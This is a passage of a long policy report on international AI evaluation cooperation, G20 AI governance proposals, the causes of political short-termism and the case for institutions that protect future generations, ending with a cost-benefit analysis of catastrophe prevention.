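The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and a study that Adan and colleagues published in November 2026 found no later one. Members have instead tested models in pairs. Singapore and South Korea followed up the work on leaks by testing agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The US centre and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Two institutes are easier to organise than ten, but the other members have no say in what the pair tests.

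The full network still meets, and it presented its first guidance on good practice in Seoul in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs, and record the settings and scoring rules that others need to compare results. An official who receives a foreign report of 50 failures in 50 trials could use the guidance to identify what the report omits. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

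AISI's account mentions no agreement to accept one another's results. Such an agreement would have little effect at present, because mutual recognition mostly spares companies a second compulsory test, and neither Britain nor the United States makes testing compulsory. The EU could perhaps hire AISI's staff for an evaluation, but the Commission would still reach its own verdict. The network could start with something like the system used for chemicals. Members would accept test data that meets the guidance, but make their own decisions about the model.

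### What the Basel Committee had

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten set up the Basel Committee, a network of banking supervisors, in 1974, after the collapse of Germany's Herstatt Bank left foreign banks unpaid. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule its members agreed on in 1988, which required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Loans to companies counted in full and home mortgages at half their value, so a bank with £100 million of each needed £12 million of capital.

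The supervisors could impose the rule on their own banks, and anyone with a bank's accounts could roughly check whether it complied. The largest financial centres also supported them. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in 1987, which put pressure on Japan and other countries whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted the accord partly to impose costs on foreign competitors. The committee's success therefore owed a good deal to American power.

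AI meets one of Basel's conditions, since an incident in one country can quickly harm others, but it doesn't meet most of the others. Of the three main specialist bodies, only the EU's AI Office can impose requirements on developers. No single number measures a model's safety as a capital ratio measures a bank's cushion against losses, and a 46% pass rate means little without the list of tasks. The United States, which has the most to offer or withhold, opposes common rules, and China is outside the network.

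Basel also shows how much a network depends on its largest members. Its standards did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and Britain postponed the last of the post-crisis reforms until January 2027, partly because it was unclear what the United States would do.

### States with few specialists

Most countries have no equivalent of AISI. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes research that distinguishes gaps in infrastructure, technical staff, participation in international bodies, and the ability to enforce international norms at home. An invitation to a summit closes only the participation gap, and a country without technical staff may get little from attending.

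Countries could pool their AI staff. Five small Caribbean states have shared a telecommunications authority, ECTEL, since 2000, and it gives their national regulators technical advice. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a government needs eight kinds of AI security specialist. A country that can afford only two would have large gaps, but five such countries could cover all eight together. They would have to agree on where the staff work and whose problems come first.

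Larger regional bodies have so far done more to produce strategies than to hire staff. The African Union, which has 55 members, released a continental AI strategy in July 2024. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), the strategy is not binding, but it covers risks that the EU's risk categories do not, including electronic waste and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

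The cheapest option is to rely on other countries' evaluations. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Kenyan or Peruvian government could not have repeated AISI's work at any price, so reading its findings was far better than nothing. But AISI has little reason to test for scams that are common in Kenya.

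Kenya used the joint tests to fill some of this gap. Its staff mostly annotated answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise, but in the third they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring methods. Adan and colleagues found that four institutes besides the leaders had helped substantially with the design, and that Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running models. Canada has no record of running any either, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to run them.

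The same study covers 12 African evaluation projects. Only two, Sunbird AI's in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, controlled both the design and the resources, and only those two were highly independent. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours of processor time for one of its studies, so some useful local testing takes little computing power. None of the 12 had documented access to a model before its release, which only the developer can grant.

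Okolo and Raji object that a few rich countries and companies write the rules that everyone else follows. They point out that the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence although most African, Asian and Latin American countries had no part in them. Raustiala had found that older networks also tended to spread American and European rules to weaker states.

A small state can protect its freedom to decide by using foreign test data and drawing its own conclusions, but others would still choose what gets tested. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Joint tests would then take longer to organise, but this would cost little compared with building a national institute. Kenya has already written the fraud tasks, so it could start by running them.

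### The proposal for a G20 agreement

Britain takes over the G20 presidency later in December 2026, and Prime Minister Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The Straits Times lists maximising AI's benefits as one of his principles and does not mention misuse, so the compact's contents may not be settled. AISI is due to propose standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami. Leaders would not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

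Andy Burnham first presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States was already pressing G20 members that month not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada wanted more attention to safety and public trust. The members then approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance, which China also signed (*The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules*, Moveable Feed, 2026). In November, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026).

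Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China. Its earlier paper, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), made the case for cooperation among middle powers. These countries could agree on incident reports and test methods without the United States or China, but they would have little authority over the leading developers. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split technical standards.

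British ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). If the negotiations fail, Britain could end 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law.

Burnham might avoid part of the American objection by giving the technical work to the institutes' existing network, which includes the United States. China would then need a way to take part. Singapore, which helped lead all three joint tests, would need an invitation to the G20 talks because it is not a member.

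Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown's precedent, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. As prime minister, Brown used Britain's last G20 presidency to win support for stronger financial regulation, but he did so after governments had seen banks fail in the 2008 crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could likewise make global coordination possible, and recommends drafting treaty texts and agreeing on unacceptable risks beforehand. Even if the G20 rejects the compact's drafts in 2027, officials could keep them ready for such a crisis.

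## Political short-termism and its causes

Political short-termism is the tendency of political decisions to give later costs and benefits less weight than a stated standard requires. Without such a standard, a government that rejected a bad long-term project could be wrongly called short-termist. Keeping a draft treaty ready for a crisis costs a government very little, but most precautions cost more, and their benefits often arrive after the politicians who approved them have left office.

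### Why a politician might reject a good investment

A common standard uses a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits lose weight. Suppose a policy costs 100 now and yields 300 in year 8. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is worth this much today:

300 / 1.03^8 ≈ 237

The policy therefore passes easily. If it yielded only 120, the benefit would be worth about 95 today, and a government that refused to pay 100 for it would not be short-termist.

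Now suppose that the politician who must approve the policy cares only about credit from voters, and gets it only if she is still in office when the benefit arrives. She has to win two elections before then, with an even chance in each, so her chance of collecting the credit is one in four:

0.25 × 237 ≈ 59

She takes the blame for the full cost of 100, so she rejects the policy. To accept it, she would need at least a 42% chance of still being in office, or about a 65% chance of winning each election.

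Whether the refusal counts as short-termist depends on the discount rate. At 15%, the benefit is worth only 98, and someone who thought that rate correct would not call the refusal short-termist. People disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about duties to future people. But short-termism also harms people who are already alive, as Caney notes in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*. Most of the people who would benefit in year 8 are already alive.

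The calculation also assumes that voters give no credit in advance. If they rewarded the politician for approving the policy, it wouldn't matter whether she stayed in office until year 8. An explanation of short-termism therefore has to show why voters withhold this credit, or identify another obstacle to long-term policy.

Voters may be impatient, although a voter would have to discount the future by more than 14.7% a year to reject this policy for that reason alone. They may not notice the policy, or may not be able to tell that it prevented anything. A patient and well-informed voter may still doubt that the government will keep its promise. At a 3% discount rate, she would reject the policy if she thought there was a slightly more than 10% chance each year that a later government would cancel it. An organised group that has to pay now may block a policy that would benefit everyone else.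 The fifth possible cause is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when made no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

### What American voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether voters reward presidents for disaster relief and for preparedness, such as flood defences. It combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

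Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

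Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle. The figure rose to about $15 when they included later years, assuming an interest rate of 4% and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. This is an average for past projects, and the next project may achieve less because governments probably deal with the most urgent ones first. But even a fifth of that return would make preparedness a good investment, so the neglect counts as short-termism by this standard.

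The reason voters ignore preparedness is less clear. They did not reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters remember only recent events. Voters also did not reward larger projects more than small ones, though larger projects should be easier to notice.

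Disaster relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals, but not when the money went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them directly.

Voters can value prevention soon after a disaster and then lose interest. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller.

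Personal experience of disasters may matter less than information. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research which concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information, or have misconceptions, about its advantages over relief. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gives a hint that publicity could help. It made grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote share between 1996 and 2000 by 1.9 percentage points more in those communities than elsewhere. The government had not chosen the communities at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

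### Impatience or distrust

A voter may turn down a distant benefit because she is impatient or because she doubts it will ever arrive. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, point out that either reason would make her discount the future. To tell the two reasons apart, researchers have to vary the delay and also find out whether people expect the benefit to arrive.

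*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment on support for reforming Social Security, the American public pension programme. In two surveys in 2008, respondents read that the programme would run short of money, and that modest tax rises and benefit cuts now would prevent much larger ones later. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the trouble would begin in five years, and others in 40. Support for the reform was nearly 20% higher in the five-year version, according to Jacobs and Matthews's summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

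The first survey in *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008) had 1,067 respondents, some of whom read no assurance that the reform would work. Within that group, among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay was about 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefit was 40 years away instead of five. The delay made no detectable difference among more trusting respondents. If impatience were the main cause of the drop, it should have affected both groups.

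The researchers could randomise the delay but not people's trust, and trusting people may differ from others in ways that the survey did not measure. In the first survey, the pattern did not appear with a standard set of three questions about trust. It appeared only with the question about wasting money, and was clear only when the survey asked people whether they would pay the costs themselves. The question about wasting money fits the theory best, but researchers who try several measures are also more likely to find a pattern by chance. A later experiment, which asked people to choose between policies that differed in several respects, found that trust did not change the effect of delay. Like the earlier research, it found that citizens are less impatient than many people assume.

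Luttmer and Samwick (2011), in *The Costs and Consequences of Perceived Political Uncertainty in Social Security*, found that Americans expected to receive, on average, only about 60% of the benefits due to them under current law. A voter with the same doubts about the earlier policy would still accept it, valuing its benefit at 142 instead of 237. But she would reject any policy costing 100 whose promised benefit was worth less than about 167 today, including many good but unspectacular investments.

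A voter's doubts that the government will follow through on a long-term investment may be reasonable. If governments do often raid pension funds or cancel projects, she is right to refuse to pay. Even so, the country loses an investment that a more reliable government could have made.

Impatience probably has some effect too. In *Valuing the Future*, Gazmararian theorized that having a child makes people care more about the future, and compared new parents with otherwise similar people before and after the birth. New parents became more supportive of action on climate change. But parenthood changes much else in a person's life, so caring more about the future may explain only part of the shift.

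Politicians also act on what they think voters want, which they may misjudge. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and Jack Lucas found in 2023 that politicians prioritized short-term considerations if they believed citizens wanted them to. A politician who overestimates her voters' impatience could reject a long-term policy that those voters would have supported.

### Spending before elections

The economist William Nordhaus gave the classic theory of how governments time economic policy around elections in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). He assumed that voters judge a government by the economy's past performance and give recent months more weight. A government can then stimulate the economy to reduce unemployment before an election, with the resulting inflation coming afterwards. He concluded that even a perfect democracy with such voters "will make decisions biased against future generations".

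Later researchers looked for the same pattern in government budgets. In *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005), Adi Brender and Allan Drazen studied 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. Deficits rose in election years, but the pattern disappeared when they excluded countries holding their first few elections after becoming democratic. Voters and journalists in older democracies may be better at recognising when a government runs a deficit to win votes. Brender and Drazen's 2008 study of 74 countries found no evidence that deficits helped leaders win re-election, and in older democracies an election-year deficit reduced their chances.

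These studies measured total deficits. A government could leave its deficit unchanged and still move money from flood defences to something voters notice sooner, so the results do not rule out short-termism in how established democracies spend.

### How re-election can improve conduct

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that Brazilian mayors who could run for another term misappropriated less federal money than those who could not. This is the opposite of what one might expect if elections cause short-termism. Mayors in Brazil can serve only two terms in a row. The study used federal audits of local governments to estimate the share of federal money lost to fraud, diversion and inflated bills. First-term mayors misappropriated 27% less than second-term mayors. With average federal transfers of $2 million, a second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more.

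Second-term mayors might steal more because their towns are more corrupt, or because they have had longer to learn how. To test the first explanation, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the mayor had barely won re-election with towns where the mayor had barely lost to a newcomer. To test the second, they compared first- and second-term mayors with equal political experience. They still found more corruption among second-term mayors in both comparisons, though they could not completely rule out learning.

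The prospect of re-election gives politicians a reason to care about the next few years as well as a reason to neglect later ones. Voters cannot re-elect a mayor in her last term, so she has no electoral reason to avoid stealing or to build a flood wall. First-term mayors attracted more federal money for public works than mayors in their last term, and the gap widened as the election approached. This timing is consistent with politicians wanting credit before the vote, but their towns did receive the money.

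### Plans that stop looking best

Short-termism can arise even if voters are patient and well informed and the government wants only what is best for them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of houses on a floodplain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would gain 20 by living there, floods would do 80 of damage to their houses, and levees to prevent it would cost 50. It is best if nobody builds there, because the houses would bring a gain of 20 but require levees costing 50.

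The government announces that it will never build levees. If people believed this, they would stay away, since building there would gain them 20 but lose them 80 in flood damage. But they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will spend 50 on levees rather than allow 80 of damage. They build, the government pays for the levees, and the country is 30 worse off than if everyone had stayed away. The government made a sensible decision at each point, but it could not make its original plan believable. A law against building on the floodplain would have solved the problem, provided later governments did not repeal it.

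This problem gives voters good reason to distrust promises. It also makes the American preference for disaster relief more harmful. A president who wins votes by paying flood victims has even less reason to keep a promise not to compensate people who build in dangerous places, and people who expect the money have less reason to build elsewhere.

### When democracies do invest

Democracies sometimes accept large costs now for distant benefits. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs identifies three conditions that such a policy must meet. Politicians need some protection from losing votes over its costs. They also need to believe predictions about its effects, which are harder to make for distant years. Finally, organised groups have to accept the costs rather than shift them to others.

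His third hurdle changes the usual picture of interest groups. Trade unions and employers' associations often look further ahead than voters because they have staff who study how a policy will affect their members. Such a group may therefore accept a cost today to avoid a larger one in 20 years, but it will normally try first to shift the future cost to another group.

Canada's pension reform of 1998 overcame all three obstacles, according to Jacobs's *The Politics of When* (2008). The Canada Pension Plan faced no immediate crisis, but official forecasts in the mid-1990s showed that it would run out of money unless contributions rose from 5.6% of pay to 14.2% by 2030. The governing Liberals had some protection from voters because two parties split the right-wing vote.

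Ontario's government, which was close to business, wanted to cut benefits and limit contributions to 10%. Quebec's government, which had ties to the unions, wanted to keep benefits and raise contributions gradually. Either province could block a reform, so neither could impose the costs on the other side. They agreed to raise contributions to 9.9% within six years, trim benefits modestly and invest the surplus. On pay of $40,000, total contributions would rise from $2,240 a year to $3,960, but would not have to rise to $5,680 later.

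Britain faced a similar choice in 1986 but decided differently. Margaret Thatcher's government first proposed replacing the earnings-related state pension with private savings. This would have cost many employers an extra 3% of pay immediately but saved them more in later decades. Employers objected, and the cabinet instead cut the pensions of people who would retire much later. Jacobs argues that employers could refuse the investment because power was concentrated in a cabinet that listened to them, and the future pensioners' allies could not block the cuts.

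These cases suggest that political systems in which many bodies can block a decision can encourage investment by preventing groups from shifting costs to one another, even though people often blame such systems for short-termism. In 1977 and 1983, politicians in the United States, where Congress and the president share power, also raised pension taxes early, although an imminent shortage of money made the increases easier to defend politically.

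The theory is based on a handful of pension reforms, all of which Jacobs chose because politicians had some protection from voters. Pensions also suit the theory unusually well, because both the people who pay and the people who benefit are well organised, and actuaries can predict retirements fairly well. If the people who would suffer later are not organised, a group that wants to avoid a burden now can shift it to them with little resistance. Jacobs accepts that his argument does not cover such problems.

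### Which causes have the best support

Voters' failure to reward prevention is the cause with the strongest evidence, because Healy and Malhotra studied real votes in thousands of counties and could compare the spending voters overlooked with its returns. Their evidence covers one type of policy in one country, in elections up to 2004. Distrust has the next strongest evidence. It explains the results of the American pension experiment better than impatience does, but the contrary result on trust leaves its importance uncertain.

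The case studies give good reason to think that organised groups can block investments, as British employers did, but they are too few to show how often this happens. The time inconsistency argument is logically sound, but how often the problem occurs is just as hard to estimate. The evidence is weakest for the popular view that voters are too impatient and for the claim that established democracies regularly run up deficits to win elections.

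These rankings could change with newer data. Researchers could repeat the disaster study on the American presidential elections from 2008 to 2024 and check whether voters rewarded preparedness more where local news reported on it.

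## The argument for policy beyond the electoral cycle

If governments owe nothing to the people of the distant future, they may neglect them without doing anything wrong. Many philosophers think governments do owe them something, and that this is a reason to change political institutions. Their argument has four premises:

1. The interests of future people count.
2. Present policy affects those people greatly, in ways we can partly foresee.
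3. Electoral institutions give their interests too little weight.
4. Feasible reforms would correct this at an acceptable cost to democracy.

If all four are true, governments should adopt the reforms. Tyler John and William MacAskill defend a strong version of this argument in "Longtermist Institutional Reform", a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). They are longtermists, who think protecting the distant future is especially important. They believe that future people matter as much as the living and will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), Thompson defends a more modest version, in which the living should above all leave future citizens able to govern themselves.

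### Discounting future welfare

Governments routinely give later benefits less weight. In Britain the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public spending, starts with a discount rate of 3.5% a year. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The largest part, μg, is included because people will probably be richer in the future. The Treasury expects growth (g) of 2% a year, and μ = 1 means an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. L allows for the risk that an upheaval will wipe out the benefit. Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, gives people's welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

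HM Treasury's discount rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. A benefit of £1 million in 125 years is therefore worth about £27,000 today, and since 2018 the Treasury has not counted anything beyond that point. These figures applied in June 2026, when Freeman and Groom examined them for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*.

Most of this discounting is compatible with the first premise. Someone who cares equally about everyone would still rather give a pound to a poor person now than to a rich one later. But future people may not all be rich. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves points out that the standard method treats everyone alive at a given time as equally well off, so it could undervalue flood defences for people who are still poor in a much richer world.

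Pure time preference is harder to defend. At a rate of 0.5% a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of 147 people in 1,000 years. Its defenders can argue that people may favour those close to them, as parents favour their children, but this does not justify a steady yearly reduction, because a stranger born in 500 years is hardly more distant from us in that sense than one born in 300. Most people also do not seem to hold this preference. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which found that people valued future lives less mainly because they doubted that the benefits would arrive. When Frederick allowed for this doubt, the difference disappeared.

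### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Major policies change which people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two these policies change who exists. Suppose a government uses up cheap energy, and people in 2300 have worse lives as a result, though still worth living. Under another policy those people would never have been born, so the government has not made any of them worse off, and it is hard to say whom it has wronged.

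One reply is that duties can be owed to whoever turns out to exist. *Democracy and Future Generations* (González-Ricoy, Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests giving rights to future people as a type rather than as particular individuals. Similarly, a fire safety rule protects whoever is living in a flat when a fire starts. However, this reply gives up the common idea that a wrong must leave someone worse off than she would otherwise have been.

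Another reply is to compare outcomes. It would be better if the people of 2300 had good lives than if a different set of people had bad ones. Thompson sees two disadvantages in the utilitarian form of this reply, which adds up everyone's welfare. It could favour an enormous population with barely tolerable lives over a smaller, happier one. It could also fail to motivate voters, because they care most about harm to individuals.

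The non-identity problem therefore makes the duty harder to explain, but it gives little reason to think that poisoning the water supply in the year 2300 would be acceptable. It doesn't affect duties to children who are already alive.

The first premise also leaves open how much the living owe. González-Ricoy thinks we owe today's children equality but owe the unborn only sufficiency, meaning conditions that let them meet their basic needs. On his view, a government can pass some debts on to richer descendants and does not have to guess what they will want.

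### Deep uncertainty

Nobody knows what people will want in 2300. Thompson notes that they may not care for national parks or need renewable fuels, and accepts that we therefore can't plan for all their needs. But he thinks it safe to assume they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. They will also need some way to decide together what to do about the problems they inherit. Because we don't know what they will want, we have reason to protect their ability to make decisions.

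James Lenman took the worry further in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), arguing that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of all the effects of our actions. A new flood wall changes who meets and has children, and a distant descendant of one of those couples might start a war. The usual reply is that the wall is just as likely to prevent a war, so the two possibilities cancel out. John and MacAskill apply the same idea to legislation. They think lawmakers should ignore a distant effect only if there is no reason to think it more likely under the proposed policy than under the alternative.

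This reply fails when there are serious reasons on both sides. Research that makes viruses more infectious might lead to better vaccines, but a virus might also escape the laboratory. These effects do not simply cancel out, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against each other. The second premise is therefore strongest for physically lasting or irreversible effects, such as the extinction of a species, and much weaker for effects like that of a school curriculum on politics in 2300.

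### Democracies and autocracies

Thompson gives two reasons why democracies neglect later generations, besides impatience and politicians' wish for results within their term. Democracies expect people to judge laws by how the laws affect them, which leaves out anyone not yet born. They also tend to favour the old, as when American workers pay for pensions more generous than they can expect to receive themselves.

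However, the alternatives to democracy seem to be worse. According to the Blog of the APA, democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children. Democracy also correlates strongly with countries' scores on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, though this may be partly because democracies tend to be richer. Thompson adds that democracies are less willing to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal. China's Great Leap Forward, which was supposed to industrialise the country quickly, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

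Democracies can do better than autocracies and still not do enough, so the third premise can survive this comparison. But it does suggest that weakening elections would be a mistake. González-Ricoy also points out that democracies differ greatly in how much they borrow, how much they spend on education and how well they protect forests. Since all of them hold elections, elections alone cannot explain these differences.

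In *Designing institutions for future generations*, González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016) distinguish specialised "future-focused" institutions from ways to make ordinary institutions more "future-beneficial". González-Ricoy suggests that proportional voting, open government and low corruption may belong to the second group. A government can justify these on grounds other than their benefits to future generations, which should make them easier to adopt. The third premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about the way many electoral systems work now. American voters' failure to reward disaster preparedness supports it for benefits only a few years away.

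### Rule by the dead over the living

The fourth premise depends on which reforms a government adopts. John and MacAskill propose three that would leave elected politicians in charge: government research institutes that report on long-term trends, permanent citizens' assemblies that advise on behalf of future generations, and a requirement that lawmakers publish "posterity impact assessments" of a bill's distant effects. Their fourth proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house for future generations. Its members would be chosen largely by lot, and every law would need the house's consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

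Thomas Jefferson made the classic objection to binding later generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living and argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. A parliament that entrenches a rule to protect people in 2100 also binds those people to it.

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that only people alive in 2100 can enforce a law in 2100, so the dead never really rule them. That doesn't seem to follow, because if changing the law takes a two-thirds majority and only 60% of voters in 2100 want to change it, a requirement chosen by people long dead will stop them. They could throw out the whole constitution, but they may want to keep the rest of it.

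Thompson would allow only constraints that leave later majorities able to make informed decisions. He adapts John Locke's rule about taking land, so that each generation must leave the next "enough and as good" control over its own affairs. A constitutional guarantee of fair elections would pass this test, while a permanent ban on public borrowing probably would not.

Doing nothing also constrains later generations, often more than reform does. People in 2100 could repeal an unwelcome clause with enough votes, but they could not bring back an extinct species. González-Ricoy therefore argues that existing institutions need justifying as much as the proposed reforms do.

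### Who may speak for the unborn

Future people cannot choose, instruct or dismiss a representative. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that officials may invoke future generations to advance their own aims, since the unborn cannot contradict them. One official could claim that future people need lower public debt, another that they need more public investment, and each might be right about different future people.

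González-Ricoy compares such an official to a doctor who treats an unconscious patient. The doctor cannot get the patient's consent, but her treatment is legitimate if it serves the patient's interests. The comparison works best when nearly everyone would want the same thing, as with emergency surgery. It therefore gives more support to officials who protect basic needs than to those who take sides on tax or borrowing.

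*Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for giving the unborn a representative. One is the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If the unborn had equal votes, they could outvote the living on almost everything. The other reason is that representation might lead to fairer policies. This is easier to defend, but it means a government should abolish the representative if policies don't improve.

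The fourth premise depends on how well such institutions work in practice. Rutsche (2017), reviewing the collection *Institutions for Future Generations* (edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries), complained that the book rarely discussed whether its proposals were feasible or would last.

The loss to democracy also grows with the representative's power. Thompson opposes reserving seats in parliament for the future, partly because some proposals would give environmentalists an extra vote. He prefers independent trustees who could delay a law that threatened future democracy but would need a court's agreement to stop it. The fourth premise is plausible for bodies that only advise or delay laws briefly, but much less so for an upper house with a veto.

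### An argument that needs only the living

Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a common longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify enormous sacrifices. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. The objection has less force against Thompson or a sufficiency view, since a government can care about future people without giving their existence unlimited weight.

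Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year US programme to prevent one. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Their cautious calculation has four steps:

1. **Cost.** The items add up to $319.6 billion, and they allow $400 billion.
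2. **Lives saved.** They assume that the programme reduces the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Each American's risk therefore falls by about 0.055 points, and 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives.
3. **Value.** At $7 million per life, this is worth about $1.27 trillion.
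4. **Discounting.** They count all the benefits as arriving after ten years and use a rate of 7%, so $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

The $7 million figure is the lowest that the US Department of Transportation uses, and it is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

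The benefits are about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share, $517 billion, would justify the programme by itself. Shulman and Thornley think less cautious figures are more realistic:

| Input | Cautious figure | Less cautious figure | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 5 times |
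| Value of a life | $7 million | $11.8 million | 1.7 times |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% | 1.5 times |

With all three changes, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

### How much depends on the reduction in risk

The estimated reduction in risk affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but gives no independent reason to believe the estimate. With the other cautious figures unchanged, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. At 0.01 points, it would return $65 billion in benefits on $400 billion of spending.

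They offer more support for the size of the risk itself. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Ord's estimates work out to about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. To reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the programme would need to remove only about a twentieth of it, but more than half if the true risk is ten times lower. The estimates are largely Ord's own judgement, and Shulman and Thornley call the ones for AI the most speculative.

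Putting everything into one programme can also hide poor investments. Monitoring American water for pathogens accounts for about $122 billion of the cost, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Yet AI makes up more than half the risk in Ord's figures. The AI work might therefore make the whole programme appear worthwhile even if the monitoring was a waste of money. A government should run the calculation separately for each item.

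Even a programme with excellent returns may not get funded. Shulman and Thornley accept that politicians have little incentive to prevent catastrophes, and hope that campaigners will change public opinion. The research institutes that John and MacAskill propose could help by regularly publishing a report on these risks, which would be useful even to voters who care only about themselves.

### Pandemic preparedness

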